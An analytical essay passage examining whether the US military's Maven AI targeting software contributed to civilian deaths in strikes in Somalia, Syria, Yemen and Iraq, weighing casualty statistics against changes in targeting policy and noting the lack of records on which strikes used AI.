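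A better comparison would use three periods: the strict rules without Maven, the looser rules without Maven from April to December 2017, and the looser rules with Maven. If the death rate per strike rose between the first two periods and then stayed level, policy would be the more likely cause. If it rose only in the third, it would be more likely that Maven contributed. But the middle period has perhaps 30 strikes, and at a rate of one in seven, only about four would involve reported civilian casualties. The comparison would also require a record of which later strikes used the software.

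Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that secrecy makes the role of AI almost impossible to establish. His narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, seems fair. Maven may still have reduced it, because nobody knows how many civilians the same 153 strikes would have killed without it. The change in policy is the better-supported explanation for the first rise in strikes, and AI's contribution to the deaths could be anything from none to large.

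### The vehicle at Barisha

One case from this period links Maven to a particular attack. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American cameras were watching the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving a labourer named Barakat home from an olive press.

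Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters, not an armed drone, fired on the vehicle. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. He told NPR that they were coming home from work. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated but never released the results.

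If Shabibi's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that people had missed. Nothing in the account suggests that Maven labelled the men as fighters, so people made the disputed judgement that an unexpected vehicle near a dangerous raid was a threat. Troops on the ground had reason to fear that al-Baghdadi's guards were coming to help him, and little time to check. Confirmation bias or ordinary fear could explain a mistake here at least as well as too much trust in the software.

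Maven may still have been a cause of the deaths, because the vehicle might have driven past if nobody had noticed it. A force that detects more objects but judges each one no more carefully than before will make more mistakes in total. Suppose a crew wrongly attacks one in 20 of the civilian vehicles it notices near a raid. A detector that raises the number noticed from 20 to 60 would raise the number of wrongful attacks from one to three, even if every detection were correct.

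The same ability can protect people. Lawfare mentions another raid in which an algorithm found someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. In a different raid, an algorithm might find a child near the target. The outcome of a detection depends on what the commander asks next and whether the rules require an answer before anyone fires.

### Two campaigns in Yemen

American forces bombed the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, in two recent campaigns. Operation Poseidon Archer, which President Biden began with Britain after Houthi attacks on shipping, lasted from January 2024 to January 2025. President Trump's Operation Rough Rider lasted from 15 March to 6 May 2025. Both campaigns used warplanes and ship-launched missiles as well as drones, so they are better evidence about targeting policy than about drone crews.

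Yemen Data Project, an independent monitor, recorded both campaigns. It counted 339 American strikes in the second and fewer in the first.

| | Poseidon Archer | Rough Rider |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 12 months | 53 days |
| Strikes | Fewer than 339 | 339 |
| Civilians killed | 21 | At least 238 |
| Civilian deaths per 100 strikes | More than 6 | 70 |

The second campaign therefore killed up to 11 times as many civilians per strike. The ratio depends on the number of earlier strikes. If there were 300, the first campaign killed seven civilians per 100 strikes and the ratio is ten.

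Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) gives a similar death toll for the 2025 campaign, at least 224 civilians in at least 30 incidents. From 2002 until that campaign began, Airwars had recorded at least 258 civilians killed by American action in Yemen, according to Middle East Eye (2025). That total includes Poseidon Archer.

Counts of strikes differ much more than counts of deaths. Airwars cites a figure of more than 1,000 American strikes for Rough Rider, three times the Yemen Data Project's number. Most of the difference probably comes from what each source counts as a strike. The Yemen Data Project treats everything that hits one location within about an hour as one strike, so four bombs on a depot count once. Comparing deaths per location in one campaign with deaths per bomb in another would be meaningless. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)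 reports a count of 930 American strikes from December 2023 to January 2025. Using that count and the figure of 1,000 for Rough Rider also gives a roughly tenfold increase in deaths per strike, though it isn't clear that the two use the same unit.

Two attacks account for much of the 2025 toll. Strikes on the Ras Isa fuel port killed 80 civilians and a strike on a detention centre holding African migrants killed 68, according to figures the Pentagon accepted in 2026. Monitors put the combined toll at about 152. The other 337 strikes killed some 86 civilians, or 26 per 100 strikes. That is still as much as four times the earlier rate, so the two attacks alone do not explain the increase.

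Common Dreams reports that the Pentagon acknowledges 153 civilian deaths in Rough Rider, while the Yemeni group Mwatana for Human Rights estimates 208. Even the Pentagon's lower figure is seven times the Yemen Data Project's total for the whole previous campaign.

Software is unlikely to be the main explanation. Central Command was already using Maven to identify targets by February 2024, a month into the first campaign, so the technology was available in both campaigns. The number of Maven users was growing quickly, so greater reliance on it in 2025 could have made some difference, but none of these casualty counts shows how many strikes in either campaign used it.

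Changes in policy fit the timing better. ProPublica's sources said the Trump administration allowed lower-ranking officers to authorise lethal force and widened the categories of target. The Guardian reported that Airwars also interpreted the higher death rate as a sign of changed American policy. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation, supported by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, that links civilian deaths in the four countries to the rules on authorising strikes and on how much harm commanders may accept. The investigation found that operations in the first months of Trump's second term killed 2.3 civilians for every combatant, the highest ratio under any president it examined. The data end in May 2025, so that ratio probably reflects the Yemen campaign more than a general pattern.

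The Americans meant to hit the port at Ras Isa, and most of the dead worked there. A perfectly accurate detector would only have confirmed that the target was a port. The legal questions are whether the port was a military objective, whether the expected deaths were excessive, and whether the attackers could have warned the workers or struck when fewer were present. Human Rights Watch called the attack an apparent war crime. If that is right, the violation followed from what commanders were willing to attack, and a reviewer with no automation bias might still have approved it.

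At the detention centre, by contrast, the force may have misunderstood what the building was. Amnesty International said the attack appeared indiscriminate. An outdated file, an unchecked recommendation or a deliberate decision to accept the risk could have contributed to it. The Pentagon has acknowledged 68 deaths, but that does not establish which of these factors was involved.

The timing makes it harder to blame this campaign on the cuts in civilian harm staff. The programme was already falling apart in late February 2025, but its offices shrank gradually until the autumn, and some advisers may still have been at work during the bombing. Officials reportedly shut the Center out when it tried to examine strikes in the campaign. Ignoring an adviser can have the same result for the people being bombed as dismissing one, so counting posts would miss part of the institution's influence.

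This does not make every death in 2025 unlawful. The two campaigns also had different aims, and commanders who attack launch sites in remote areas will usually kill fewer civilians than those who attack ports and leaders' homes, even with the same rules and equally careful staff. To isolate the effect of policy, researchers would have to compare similar targets in both campaigns, such as houses in the same city, and record the time of day and the weapon used.

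### No record of which strikes used AI

For most American strikes, outsiders cannot begin that comparison for AI. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. This was the first time the US military had publicly linked Maven to individual strikes.

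One of that night's strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The US military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. When Airwars and The Independent asked in 2026 whether AI had contributed to the error, a Central Command spokesperson first said that a comprehensive investigation had found no indication of AI in the targeting process. The spokesperson then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore described.

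Both answers could be true if investigators found no indication of AI because they never looked for it. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments, including those released to the *New York Times*, and reports that none examined the technology used to choose the target. The staff who assess casualties may also lack access to Maven's logs, in which case the people responsible for explaining al-Rawi's death could not have found a record of the software's role even if one existed.

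The lack of a record also does not show that AI caused his death. Maven might have identified the car correctly, and the estimate that nobody was nearby might have been wrong. Maven might also have had nothing to do with that target. Only the nomination file could show which happened, and only if it recorded whether software or a person first proposed the car and what the reviewer then checked.

Other records have become less detailed. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts at least 207 American strikes in Somalia since Trump returned to office, compared with 48 under Biden, and notes that Africa Command's announcements no longer include casualty assessments. In May 2026 Cooper said he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions used in Iran, and that the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes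 on schools and hospitals. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents of civilian harm in Iran. The abandoned database could have helped the military check such reports.

The Pentagon made Maven permanent in March 2026 by designating it a "program of record", which is meant to secure long-term funding. Foreign Policy In Focus's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account after grave civilian harm. It also reports that Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If so, researchers studying that war will find hardly any strikes made without Maven to use as a comparison. They would instead have to compare strikes where reviewers checked Maven's information against another source with strikes where reviewers did not, which would require the logs.
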